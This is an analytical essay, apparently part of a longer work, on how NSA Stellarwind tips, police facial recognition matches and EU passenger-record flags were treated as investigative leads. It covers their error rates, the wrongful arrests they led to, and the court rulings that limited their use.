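A dashed line called a tearline divided each NSA report. The text above it identified the program and was Top Secret. The text below contained only what the FBI could pass on. At first two FBI analysts, and for about a year only one, looked up the numbers from the lower part in FBI and public databases and wrote to the relevant field offices. They told the offices that the information came from "an established and reliable source" and was "for lead purposes only". Agents could use it as background while developing their own leads, but not in affidavits, subpoenas or court proceedings. The FBI said this restriction was meant to protect the NSA's source and methods, and it was unrelated to how often the tips were wrong.

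The analysts also assigned each lead to one of three kinds. An action lead required the office to take a particular step, a discretionary lead let the office decide whether to do anything, and a lead sent "for information" required nothing, except perhaps passing it to the right colleague. In the first months most Stellarwind leads were action leads, so agents had to act quickly on tips they were forbidden to rely on in court.

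Many agents did not see how they could act on the tips. To open an investigation, they needed "predication", meaning facts or allegations that pointed to a crime or a threat. They also needed it to issue a national security letter, which the FBI uses to demand a subscriber's details from a phone company without asking a judge. When agents called headquarters to ask what the tips were based on, the analyst could only repeat that the source was reliable and sensitive.

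The secrecy also led agents to misjudge whether a tip was new. Some complained of "circular reporting" because the numbers they received were already in their own files. According to one of the analysts, these tips were usually new reports of a foreign contact, but they looked repetitive because the agents did not know that the NSA was involved. Reporting could also be truly circular if the FBI gave a Stellarwind number to another agency and that agency asked the NSA to analyse it, since the result could come back to the FBI as a new report.

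The NSA rated each tip, which gave agents one indication of its strength. About 5% of the tips from bulk records received what seems to have been the top rating (its name is redacted). But about half of the leads sent to the Detroit and Seattle offices were action leads, so agents there must have spent much of their time on tips that the NSA thought weaker. From early 2003 the FBI set its own priorities and generally stopped passing on the ratings.

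The FBI unit responsible for the tips got a new head in September 2002. He had received such tips as an agent in Chicago and had thought them "stupid" and "not sensible". He argued that agents could investigate well without knowing the NSA's methods, provided they got some context. He sent an agent to the NSA for a couple of weeks to explain what field agents needed, and by his account the reports improved. From February 2003 a small FBI group, Team 10, worked at the NSA full time.

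A field supervisor who complained about the leads wanted to know who else used the foreign phone, how many calls there were and how long they lasted. These details would not have revealed how the NSA got its records. The unit chief's remedy worked because people at the NSA had the missing context and could add it.

### A category for tips without grounds

In July 2003, headquarters took over issuing national security letters for Stellarwind numbers, one of two changes that year that dealt with the complaint about grounds. It issued the letters from an administrative file, although FBI policy required an investigative one, and did not correct this until November 2006. The officials involved believed that existing investigations of al-Qaeda gave them enough grounds. Even so, the FBI was telling agents to keep the tips out of subpoenas while headquarters used them to compel companies to hand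 over records.

In October the Attorney General issued guidelines that created the "threat assessment", which is a type of inquiry rather than a finished assessment written by analysts. It allowed agents to collect information about a person or group without the facts required to open an investigation, so the FBI could now pursue tips that had fallen short of its old threshold. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in 2015 that the category was a result of Stellarwind. The inspectors general said only that the change addressed some of the agents' complaints.

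A typical threat assessment began with searches of government and commercial databases, which could reveal details about everyone in a household and their acquaintances. Agents often then interviewed the subscriber, and most people cooperated. The agents could not say why they had come, so they asked about contacts in certain countries or with certain phone numbers.

Several interviews in Seattle showed how an accurate tip could mislead. People abroad who had no phone at home had called relatives in America using a local shop's prepaid service. Someone involved in terrorism may well have used the same phone. The link between the shop's number and the Seattle family's number was real, but it was not evidence that the family was involved in terrorism.

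None of the agents whom the inspectors general interviewed could recall opening an investigation because of a threat assessment of a phone number. Agents usually reported that the number had no connection with terrorism. That report generally still went into FBI databases, along with whatever they had learned about the subscriber. Under the compromise, a wrong lead counts as a minor mistake, but here each one could leave a lasting record of someone who had done nothing wrong.

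### From leads to warrant applications

The rule that the tips be used only as leads began to break down within months. James Baker headed the Justice Department office that prepared applications to the surveillance court. Late in 2001 he read one that described connections between phone numbers in what he called "strange, unattributed language". The lawyer handling the case told him that nobody at the FBI would disclose the source, except to say that it was part of a "special collection". Baker refused to let the application go forward. A colleague then pressed the White House until it allowed Baker to learn about the program.

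The inspectors general thought the FBI's restriction was reasonable and made in good faith, but concluded that it could not keep program information out of court applications. Baker noticed the passage because its wording was odd. He might have missed it if the drafter had attributed it to a confidential source, as usual.

Baker then designed a procedure known as "scrubbing". His office listed the NSA information in each terrorism application, along with the phones and accounts that the FBI wanted to monitor. The NSA checked the lists against Stellarwind. At first, affected applications went to the court's presiding judge, Royce Lamberth, the only judge who knew of the program. Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, who succeeded him in May 2002, had the Justice Department remove the Stellarwind information. She also asked to be told whenever the removal weakened the evidence for a warrant.

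Kollar-Kotelly wanted to know whether the FBI had ever received a tip about a phone it was now asking to monitor. Baker told her that nobody could trace the tips in time, and compared those in FBI files to "salt in soup". He was wrong, because the FBI and NSA had some ability to trace them. The court did not require this check for almost two years.

In March 2004 the judge added it, and the procedure became a test of independence:

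1. An FBI lawyer listed every phone number and e-mail address in the draft application.
2. Team 10 checked whether each had appeared in a Stellarwind report, and whether it was in the part below the tearline that went to field offices.
3. If so, the team looked up when the number had first come to the FBI's attention by another route.
4. The number could stay if the FBI had developed its own interest in it independently of the program, or would inevitably have found it through normal investigation.
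5. Otherwise the lawyers removed it. If it was important to the case for a warrant, they could take the question to the judge.

The test drew on the American rule that excludes illegally obtained evidence from criminal trials, which has exceptions for an independent source and for inevitable discovery. In one case the FBI had obtained a phone number with a national security letter dated before the Stellarwind report, so the number could stay. In another the FBI had no earlier record of a business's number. Lawyers argued that agents would have found it anyway, because they were already investigating a person connected with the business and could have got the number from phone records, from rubbish or by following him.

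The first of these arguments is much stronger than the second. A date in a file shows that the FBI had another route to the number, and checking that date doesn't require understanding the tip. Inevitable discovery is a claim about what would have happened. The government's lawyers made it after they knew the tip's contents, with no opposing lawyer present, and it is easy to describe how investigators could have found something once they have already found it.

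The check also looked for particular numbers. Suppose a tip about one phone led agents to a person, and they then found a second phone that the NSA had never reported. The second phone would pass the check, although the FBI might never have found it without the tip. The compromise would treat this as successful follow-up because the agents had gathered their own evidence, but the second phone could still be tainted under a strict reading of the legal rule. Kollar-Kotelly was protecting the court from appearing to approve a program whose legality it had not ruled on, which was a separate matter from the accuracy of the tips.

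The inspectors general found no case in which the procedure kept the FBI from getting a warrant. A senior FBI lawyer said that the FBI had already known about the number in nearly every case, and the judge generally accepted the government's arguments. In one or two cases she had information removed that was arguably necessary to the application, but still approved the warrant. The tips may have added little to applications, or the test may have been easy to pass.

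The arrangement took a lot of work to run. Baker had to ask his lawyers to change applications without telling them why, and he reassigned some cases because the lawyers were uncomfortable signing the applications. Until November 2004, Kollar-Kotelly heard all the affected cases herself, some at home on Sundays.

### Into finished intelligence

The inspectors general describe no comparable test for finished intelligence. Analysts at the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines terrorism reporting from across the government, told the inspectors general that when they knew an NSA report came from Stellarwind, they reviewed it like any other NSA report and, where appropriate, used it in work for senior officials, such as the President's Terrorism Threat Report. The word "knew" implies that at other times they used program material without knowing its source.

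This leak is more serious than the one Baker found, at least for the compromise. The analysts evaluated what they received and did not rate it above their other sources. But an analyst who doesn't know that a report rests on a chain of phone contacts cannot tell readers about the weaknesses of that method, such as shared phones.

The CIA's Inspector General found that the agency had no means of comprehensively tracking how it had used program information (Inspectors General of the DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI, 2009). Even CIA officers with clearance would not have known the full extent of the reporting. If a tip later proved wrong, the CIA had no reliable way to find every analysis that had drawn on it.

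### What the tips were worth

FBI headquarters did not require field offices to report the results of the tips until October 2004, so for three years the FBI could not have said how often the tips were useful. One FBI manager recalled getting little feedback from the field except "You're sending us garbage." The NSA wanted reports on the results so that it could improve its analysis.

In January 2006 the FBI, with a statistician's help, drew a random sample of the phone numbers and e-mail addresses that the NSA had provided from 2001 through 2005. About 30 analysts spent a week tracing what had become of each one. They counted a tip as significant if it led to the identification of a terrorist, the deportation of a suspected terrorist, or an informant who could report on terrorists. Opening an investigation was not enough. By this standard, 1.2% of the tips were significant.

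Headquarters had filtered out 28% of the sampled tips and never sent them to a field office, and the offices had reported no result for another 22%. The analysts counted both groups as not significant. At these rates, agents would have received 720 of every 1,000 tips, and 12 of those would have been significant, or one in 60. The true share may have been higher, because the study largely missed discretionary leads and the FBI refused to ask field offices what they remembered, for fear of exposing the program. On the other hand, one of the tips counted as significant concerned a number the field office was already investigating.

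The statement that two phones had been in contact may have been right nearly every time, as it was in Seattle, but the suspicion that came with it usually proved wrong or at least led nowhere. The 1.2% figure is therefore also not quite the program's precision.

A second study covered the tips the NSA drew from bulk e-mail records between August 2004 and January 2006. It found no significant contributions, although many of the related investigations were still open. Separately, the FBI's general counsel, Valerie Caproni, had looked for wiretap tips that helped investigations and found "a couple". The Democrat-Gazette mistakenly described the e-mail study as a review of the wiretapping part of the program.

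Senior officials valued the program anyway. Robert Mueller, then FBI director, said he would not judge a program's potency by "the percentage of hits", and that after the attacks of 11 September his philosophy was "no lead goes unaddressed". A briefing paper for his deputy argued that investigations draw on many sources, and that the FBI's inquiries may have disrupted plots before they formed. Other officials said a tip about a known suspect could still help advance a case. Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA, thought the program had helped show that terrorists were less embedded in the United States than people had feared.

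Mueller was right that a low percentage of useful tips does not by itself show that the tips were not worth following. By the earlier calculation, if one tip in 60 is useful, following them all is worthwhile when the benefit of one success outweighs the burden of 60 inquiries plus the harm done to 59 other people. Finding someone about to carry out an attack could easily justify that. But the argument depends on some evidence of how valuable the successes were, and none of the field agents interviewed could name an investigation in which the tips had played a significant role. The claim about plots that never formed cannot be tested. The inspectors general concluded that the program had value in some investigations but generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work.

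The calculation also assumes that agents have time to pursue every lead. One field supervisor said that headquarters had turned the field offices into "insurance carriers", responsible for every lead but without the details they needed to decide which to pursue first. Hayden said that the FBI had treated the leads as "something certain" when they were only "narrow threads". This is understandable, because agents received the leads as orders to act on information from a reliable source. They had no way of knowing that the source was reliable only about who had called whom.

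### FBI assessments since 2018

The FBI kept using threat assessments after Stellarwind ended. In 2008 the Attorney General shortened the name to "assessment", and the FBI now uses assessments for ordinary crime as well as threats to national security. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined their use in *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026). It reports that agents need an authorised purpose and a clear objective but no "particular factual predication", a standard that the FBI's own guide describes as less than "information or allegation".

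The guide illustrates the threshold for an assessment with a marina owner who reports that five Middle Eastern men have rented a boat and asked for charts. That report alone does not justify an assessment, but one may be justified if the men also asked the owner to circle military installations and nuclear power plants on the charts. An agent who receives an unexplained flag has no such detail, only the sender's word that something is suspicious.

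During an assessment, agents can search records, interview people, use informants and watch someone in public. In the most common type of assessment, they can also get a grand jury subpoena for the name behind a phone number or online account. Agents had doubted that a Stellarwind tip gave them grounds to get that kind of information.

From 2018 through 2024 the FBI opened and closed about 127,000 assessments. About 124,000 were of the most common type, and the FBI converted 14% of those into investigations. Comparing this with the 1.2% does not show that tips have improved, because conversion only means that the FBI decided to look further, which the 2006 study did not count as success. Most of the tips behind these assessments come from the public, informants and other government agencies, and GAO does not count separately those that began with a machine's output.

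The FBI can also close an assessment by mistake. In 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general reported weaknesses in the assessment process that may have kept the FBI from fully investigating some people who later carried out terrorist attacks. An agent who closes a lead for lack of evidence has to judge whether the tip was wrong or the check was too shallow, which is harder to do without knowing why someone sent the tip.

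Supervisors must review the common type of assessment every 30 days, but outside audits of a given field office happen only about every four years. Between audits, the FBI relies on staff to report their own breaches of the rules. Staff reported about 160 substantial breaches from 2018 to 2023, which FBI officials believe is an undercount. The FBI also uses these reports to choose what to audit, so if staff stop reporting breaches in assessments, auditors become less likely to look at assessments.

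## Facial recognition matches as investigative leads

American police departments that use facial recognition commonly tell officers to treat a match as a lead, not as grounds for an arrest. This rule exists because matches can be wrong, whereas the FBI's limit on Stellarwind tips protected the NSA's methods.

### How a face search works

A detective begins with a "probe" image, usually a still from a surveillance video. A neural network converts the face into a list of numbers. The network is trained on many photographs to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person. The software compares the probe's list with the list for each face in a database, often one of mug shots, and ranks the faces by a similarity score. A trained examiner or the detective then looks through the top candidates and may choose one.

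The numbers do not correspond to features a person would name, such as the width of a nose, so the officer can't say why two faces matched, and usually the manufacturer can't either. An examiner who chooses a candidate can give reasons for the choice, but those reasons don't explain why the software produced the match. In a deposition quoted in the Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), a Michigan state examiner explained choosing one man from hundreds of candidates by pointing to "his facial hair growth pattern, the thickness of his lips" and other details. The man, Robert Williams, had nothing to do with the crime. He may well have resembled the thief, since the software had searched for people who did, but describing the resemblance added no evidence that he was the thief.

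A similarity score also doesn't give the probability that two photos show the same person. If, hypothetically, the software wrongly matched one in every 100,000 pairs of strangers, a search of 250,000 mug shots, roughly the number in the St. Louis area's system, would turn up two or three strangers on average, even if the culprit wasn't in the database. The software is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photos, but Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project told the Washington Post that nobody had independently tested it as police use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list of possible matches.

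### The rule and how often police break it

The Detroit Police Department prints a typical version of the rule on the lead reports it sends to investigators. A search result "IS NOT TO BE CONSIDERED A POSITIVE IDENTIFICATION OF ANY SUBJECT", and officers must establish any connection to the crime through further independent investigation. The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024), which ended Williams's lawsuit against the city, includes this wording. Sellers give similar warnings. Clearview AI, which offers face searches to police, tells customers that results "should not be solely relied upon for making an arrest" (Techdirt, *Ohio Judge*).

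To find out whether police follow such rules, the Washington Post asked for their records. Its reporters identified 75 departments that use facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases where it had led to arrests. The records of 17 had too little detail to tell whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Fifteen of the other 23 departments, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

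Fifteen of the 23 departments is about two-thirds, but the share of arrests could be different, because a department counted the same whether it had made one such arrest or fifty. Including the 17 departments with vague records, the share of departments would be between 38% of the 40, if none of the 17 had made such an arrest, and 80%, if all of them had. The 35 departments that shared nothing could be better or worse than the rest. Even so, arrests of this kind took place in 12 states, so one badly run department can't explain them.

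The reporters also counted eight people whom police had wrongfully arrested after a face match. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, by Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), lists 14 as of April 2026. The ACLU has represented some of these people. The list omits Jason Vernau, whom the newspaper included, and Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose case reached a federal judge in Kentucky in November 2026. Adding those two brings the total to 16.

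Vernau's case is unusual because the software correctly identified him as the man in the surveillance video, but the bank had sent Miami police footage of the wrong customer. He had cashed a legitimate cheque at the bank on the day of the fraud, and checking the time of the transaction would have cleared him.

Simple checks would probably have cleared most of the others too. Trevis Williams, arrested in New York in 2025, was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect. Robert Dillon lived more than 300 miles from the Florida restaurant where the crime occurred. Seven of the eight people in the newspaper's count were Black, and federal tests in 2019 found that some software misidentified Black and Asian people up to 100 times as often as white men.

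### How a match becomes an identification

The arrest of Robert Williams shows how a lead can seem to acquire independent support.

1. In 2018 someone stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit, and a surveillance camera recorded the theft.
2. The state examiner searched with an image of the thief and picked Williams from the candidates.
3. Detroit police put a photo of Williams in a line-up with five others.
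4. They showed the photos to someone who worked for the shop but had not been there during the theft and had only watched the video. That person chose Williams.
5. A detective obtained an arrest warrant. ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* says the lawsuit accused the detective of misleading the magistrate by leaving facts out of the application.
6. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams at home in front of his family and held him overnight.

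The police had a match and a witness, but both relied on the same video. The witness compared the thief's recorded face with a photo of Williams, as the software and the examiner had already done. This did not independently confirm the match, just as running a second algorithm on the same noisy radar image would not independently confirm a detection.

Detroit had no policy on facial recognition when police ran the search. It adopted one in 2019 that said a match could never be the sole basis for an arrest, but that rule might not have protected Williams, because police also had the line-up. In February 2023, with the policy in force, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for robbery and carjacking after another face match and photo line-up. Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues* reports that the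 department blamed officers' handling of the line-up and defended the software.

The department had a point about the line-up, but the software had made it harder to hold a fair one. A line-up tests a witness's memory by placing the suspect among "fillers", people whom the police know to be innocent. Detectives usually suspect someone for reasons other than looks, such as a fingerprint or a quarrel with the victim. In that case, an innocent suspect should resemble the culprit no more than the fillers do, and a witness who guesses among six photos has a one-in-six chance of picking the suspect. After a face search, however, the suspect is in the line-up because they resemble the culprit. "Of course they're going to pick him," Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses, told the Washington Post, explaining that the likeness may be too close for many people to tell the two apart.

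Some invented figures show how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose a suspect has a 50% chance of being guilty, and the witness picks a guilty suspect 70% of the time. If the witness picks an innocent suspect only one time in six, being picked raises the probability of guilt to 81%. If the innocent suspect looks so much like the culprit that the witness picks him 60% of the time, the probability rises only to 54%, though the signed form looks the same.

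Officers can also pass on their confidence in a match to the witness. In St. Louis, two men beat a security guard on a train platform, leaving him with a brain injury and almost no memory of the attack. Detectives ran a blurred image of a man in a hood and a surgical mask through facial recognition software, which returned several names, including Christopher Gatlin's. Eight months after the attack, officers showed the guard six photos. He first pointed to another man. A detective kept asking questions and suggested that he imagine the two men in stocking caps, and the guard chose Gatlin.

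His choice was the only evidence in the complaint against Gatlin. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. A judge threw out the identification after watching the body-camera video. In court, Gatlin's lawyer asked the lead detective whether this was a reliable way to identify a suspect, and the detective said he did not believe so.

Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the wrongful arrests to line-ups tainted by a face match. In other cases an officer simply looked at the two photos and agreed with the software. This happened to Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had sent the suspect's picture to a mailing list, and someone on it ran a face search and replied with her name.

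The investigator told police in one Maryland county that the identification came from facial recognition, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's investigation. With no mention of the software, the first county's suspicion looked like further evidence against her.

### The Detroit settlement

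Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and, in June 2024, agreed to stricter rules for every step between the search and the arrest. The city did not admit liability, but the court can enforce the agreement for four years, during which the police may not weaken the new protections.

| Step | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| Search | A still image, and reasonable suspicion that the search will help investigate a violent crime or first-degree home invasion |
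| Choice of candidate | Approval by two examiners and a supervisor |
| Photo line-up | Independent, reliable evidence against the suspect beforehand; a witness who saw the culprit in person; an officer who does not know which photo shows the suspect; no photo taken from the face search |
| Arrest or warrant request | Independent, reliable evidence beyond the match and the line-up; written approval from two commanding officers |

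Under these rules, a match and a line-up are no longer enough to justify a warrant, as they were in Williams's arrest. Officers must also attach the lead report to any warrant request for a person it names. The report must include the probe image, any changes made to it, and anything that might make the result less reliable, such as poor light or a partly hidden face. It also gives the number of other photos of the same person in the database. If the police hold five photos of a man, for example, a magistrate could ask why the software picked out only one.

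The rules require officers to know the conditions in which the software tends to fail and to find evidence from other sources, such as DNA or phone records. None of the rules requires anyone to explain why two faces matched.

Use of the tool has fallen sharply. Detroit police ran 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025, BridgeDetroit reported. The 2025 total was 91% lower than in 2023, which implies about 100 searches that year. Only one of the nine produced a lead, compared with about 60% of 115 requests in 2020. The department credits the new policies, but they can't explain the whole decline, because the department said they took effect in August 2024, more than halfway through the year. Procedural changes that the police chief announced in 2023 and publicity over Woodruff's arrest may also have discouraged searches.

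The decline suggests that a match is less useful to detectives when they can't take it straight to a witness. They can still use the name to check where the person was and whom he called, but that takes time. It is harder to tell whether officers follow the rules in the remaining searches. According to the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026), no search violated policy between 1 January and 5 April 2026. This is the department's own count, and it covers searches, so it might miss an officer who ran a permitted search and then made an arrest on too little evidence.

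### From police policy to law

Indiana put part of the Detroit approach into a statute that took effect on 1 July 2025. Under the Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2025), police who have used a face search to identify a suspect may not hold a line-up unless they have other evidence supporting a belief that the suspect committed the crime. When the bill was in committee, it also allowed courts to exclude an identification if police had broken the line-up procedure, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services (2025). The risk of losing evidence would give officers a stronger reason to comply than an internal policy does.

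The section is narrower than Detroit's rules. It sets no minimum strength for the other evidence, so a weak fact, such as living near the scene, might be enough. It also governs only line-ups, and the Maryland police never held one for Kimberlee Williams, so it would not have helped her.

US courts have considered whether facial recognition matches establish probable cause, the level of evidence the Constitution requires for an arrest or a search warrant. In January 2025, a judge in Cleveland, Ohio, threw out evidence against Qeyeon Tolbert, a murder suspect, because police had used a Clearview match to get a search warrant. According to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*, the judge compared the match to information from an anonymous informant, which is not enough on its own.

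The police had not told the judge about the software when they applied for the warrant. They wrote that they had "received an identification" from a "Fusion center", an office that shares information between agencies. But the search had returned photos of several people, according to NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert*, a brief supporting the defence from an association of criminal defence lawyers. Prosecutors appealed. The case shows that when a court enforces a lead-only rule, it can exclude evidence that may be accurate, even about a killing.

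The Kentucky ruling went further. Florence police arrested Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, accusing him of relying solely on a face match even though the department's policy treated matches only as leads. In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith let the suit proceed. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes him as writing that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

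Meredith also refused, at this stage, to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law. If other courts agree, officers who arrest someone on a match alone could face personal lawsuits as well as discipline. The ruling doesn't bind other judges, the court hasn't yet decided the facts, and Kilmer denies wrongdoing. The judge thought there was good reason to believe that Kilmer would not have gotten a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. A magistrate can't apply the lead-only rule unless the warrant application says that the identification began with a face search. In New Jersey, a legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

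### The police case and the missing count

Police value face searches most when they have a picture of a culprit but no name. Investigators of the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol credit the software with helping them identify rioters. They then gathered phone location data, social media posts and other evidence, and the investigation as a whole produced more than 1,200 convictions. The lead-only rule worked as intended here, though the rioters had left an unusual amount of other evidence. Michigan's state police argue that without the software, examiners would have to compare images by hand, which would lengthen investigations, raise their cost and put the public at greater risk.

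Some officers and prosecutors also defend arrests made without further evidence. In January 2025 the Washington Post reported that police in Florence, who arrested Osorio, had made four arrests based on uncorroborated matches. One of the four had pleaded guilty to theft, and the other cases were pending. The local prosecutor said officers must be allowed to use common sense. The guilty plea suggests an uncorroborated match can be right, but an officer cannot tell a culprit from a close lookalike by comparing two photos.

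London's Metropolitan Police say live facial recognition has helped them make 2,100 arrests since 2024, including 100 of sex offenders, according to The Record's *UK court determines police use of live facial recognition legal*. Their cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people, so officers already have a reason to look for anyone the software correctly identifies. An American detective searching mug shots has no such reason to suspect the person who comes up. The London arrest total does not include the number of people the cameras wrongly flagged.

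Nobody can work out how often American police follow the lead-only rule, because nobody knows how many searches they run or what happens after each one. Clearview has told potential investors that 3,100 departments use its tools. Most departments do not have to report their searches, and few keep detailed records. If a detective checks an alibi and drops a false match, the rule has worked, but reporters have no arrest to find. The known wrongful arrests are therefore a poor measure of how often face searches go wrong.

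They are also likely to be an undercount. Only seven states required police or prosecutors to disclose the use of facial recognition when the newspaper investigated. Its earlier reporting, summarised in Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*, drew on records of more than 1,000 investigations and found that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants that the software had been used. An innocent person who pleads guilty to a minor charge to get out of jail may never learn that the case began with a face search.

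An audit in Detroit could provide a better count for one city. The settlement required Detroit police to review every case from February 2017 to August 2023 in which an arrest or warrant followed a face match, and to list any independent evidence that supported it. A spokesperson told BridgeDetroit in 2026 that the audit was complete but could not immediately provide a summary of its findings. The department also said it had no figures on how many arrests or convictions the technology had led to.

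## Automated matches in European air passenger records

The American rules on Stellarwind tips and face matches limited what officers could do with a match, while the European Union also limits the software that may produce one. Airlines send booking records to national police units, whose software picks out passengers for a closer look. In June 2022 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), ruled that the units may not use self-learning software for this, partly because it might be impossible to tell why the software had picked a particular passenger.

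### From booking to border

The system rests on the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/681* (2016). A passenger name record (PNR) is the information an airline keeps about a booking, such as the itinerary, contact details, means of payment and luggage. Each member state has a passenger information unit within its law enforcement services. For flights between the EU and other countries, the process runs as follows:

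1. The airline sends its records to the unit 24 to 48 hours before departure, and again once the passengers have boarded.
2. Software compares the records with police databases of wanted people and objects, and with criteria that the unit has set in advance.
3. A member of staff reviews each match individually.
4. If the match survives, the unit passes it to an authority that can act, such as the border police.
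5. That authority decides whether to question, search or arrest the passenger.

The authority may not take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person, or significantly affects them, "only by reason of the automated processing of PNR data".

Units search databases for people the police already know about, and use preset criteria to find people they don't know about who travel the way offenders do. In a review of the directive's first two years, the European Commission (2020) gave the examples of a ticket from a travel agency that traffickers are known to use, a route both longer and more expensive than a tourist would choose, and luggage that does not suit the length of the stay. Units may not base criteria on race, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation, among other things.

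### How many matches survive review

The Commission published the share of passengers whom the software flagged and the share whom the units passed on after review. The German government's answer to parliament, *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), gives more recent figures for Germany.

| | Flagged by software | Passed on after review | Share of flags removed |
|---|---|---|---|
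| EU, 2018 | 0.25% of passengers | 0.04% | 84% |
| EU, 2019 | 0.59% of passengers | 0.11% | 81% |
| Germany, 2025 | 247,042 cases | 100,406 cases | 59% |

In a letter to the Commission, the EDPB (2021), a board of the EU's data protection authorities, applied the 2019 rates to 924 million passengers. By that calculation, about 5.5 million people would have been flagged in a year, and reviewers would have cleared 4.4 million of them and passed on a million. The estimate is rough because it combines 2019 rates with 2018 passenger numbers and includes some flights whose records the units may not have collected.

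Reviewers may remove a correct flag because some booking records contain no date of birth, as the EDPB pointed out, and a name alone may not show whether the passenger is the wanted person. Flags that pass review can also be wrong. In Germany, 76,204 of the transfers in 2025 concerned objects, such as stolen passports, and the government has no figures on what came of them. If it counted these in the same way as the total, about 24,200 other transfers remain. Officers found the passenger and confirmed that they were the wanted person in 12,819 of those cases, or just over half. Some of the other passengers may have booked a flight and never taken it.

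The German figures provide little evidence about the preset criteria, the part of the system closest to an anomaly detector. These criteria produced 4,615 of the flagged cases, fewer than 2%, and the government did not say how many of those were upheld on review.

The figures suggest that a proper review is feasible. The German unit has 100 posts. If everyone in it did nothing but review matches for 220 days a year, each person would have about 11 cases a day. NGA has millions of detections a day and could not review each one that carefully.

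### The 2022 judgment

In 2017, a human rights group challenged Belgium's passenger data law. In the resulting judgment, *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU upheld the EU's passenger data directive but interpreted it narrowly.

The directive requires criteria to be "pre-determined", which the Court interpreted as excluding machine learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. The Court also said that because such technology is opaque, people might be unable to find out why a program had flagged someone. This could make human review redundant and deprive passengers of their right to an effective remedy in court, especially the chance to show that a match was discriminatory.

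The Court put so much weight on human review because the software was so often wrong. Citing the Commission's figures, it said that at least five in six of the people flagged in 2018 and 2019 had been matched incorrectly. That fits 2018 but is slightly too high for 2019, when the published rates imply about four in five. The Court held that the system's suitability for its purpose essentially depends on people checking the results properly. Software that made those checks meaningless would therefore undermine the legal case for collecting the data.

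The judgment also requires member states to give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria for the checks. A reviewer must establish whether the match concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the selection was discriminatory. The unit may pass on a match only if the review finds something that could support a reasonable suspicion. It must also document the review, and the police who receive the match must, where applicable, prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the automated result. The American framework of 2024 called only for "appropriate" human oversight and left agencies to decide what that was.

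When the software flags a passenger, an official at first only opens a booking record. The compromise would let an unexplained detection prompt this limited step, but the ruling rejects that and requires understandable criteria even at this stage. The Court's reasons concern people's rights, however, so they give no grounds for objecting when an opaque detector points a camera at an empty patch of sea.

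In a 2023 post on Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law, Thönnes and Vavoula call the ban's exact scope debatable. A neural network that engineers train once and then freeze does not change its own criteria, so it arguably falls outside the ban's wording. But it can be as opaque as one that keeps learning, so the Court's objection to opacity applies equally to it. It would also have trouble meeting the requirement that criteria be specific and that passengers be able to understand how they work. For these reasons, a broader reading of the ban that covers frozen networks seems better.

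Machine learning could still help a unit write its criteria, since the directive allows units to analyse past records for new patterns. If a network's output suggested that traffickers favour a certain combination of route and payment, staff could write the pattern down as a rule, test it on historical data and then apply it. Similarly, the mathematicians Duede describes used a network to find a conjecture, then proved it without the network. The unexplained output would guide research into criteria, and the unit would check passengers only against the written rule.

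### Reviewing a match without its reason

The Court assumed that reviewers need to know why the software flagged someone. One could reply that they need only the facts about the passenger. Nobody has to explain a radar detection once a photograph shows a trawler. Similarly, an officer could examine a passenger's bookings and police record and decide whether they justify suspicion, regardless of why the software flagged that passenger.

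An officer can check a database match without knowing how the software made it. If the software suggested that a passenger was a particular fugitive, for example, the officer could compare the passenger's birth date and passport number with the fugitive's.

Pattern matches are harder to verify, because no document states that a passenger is a trafficker. The reviewer can use the reason for the flag to decide what to check. If the system flagged a passenger because their luggage did not suit the length of their stay, the reviewer can look for an innocent explanation, such as a student moving abroad. In one of the Commission's examples, a passenger matched preset criteria for possible travel to a terrorist training camp. Analysis of the person's travel history revealed many earlier trips to the same destination and attempts to conceal it, and the authorities later confirmed a link to a violent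 extremist organisation. A reviewer with only a name and a score would have had to search the whole record for anything odd, and innocent travellers also often book late or take roundabout routes.

Even so, a reviewer might find good independent evidence after an unexplained flag, for instance that a known trafficker's credit card was used to buy the ticket. The Court said only that opaque systems were "liable" to make review redundant. That is a prediction about how reviewers behave, and it could be wrong for a well-trained unit with plenty of other information.

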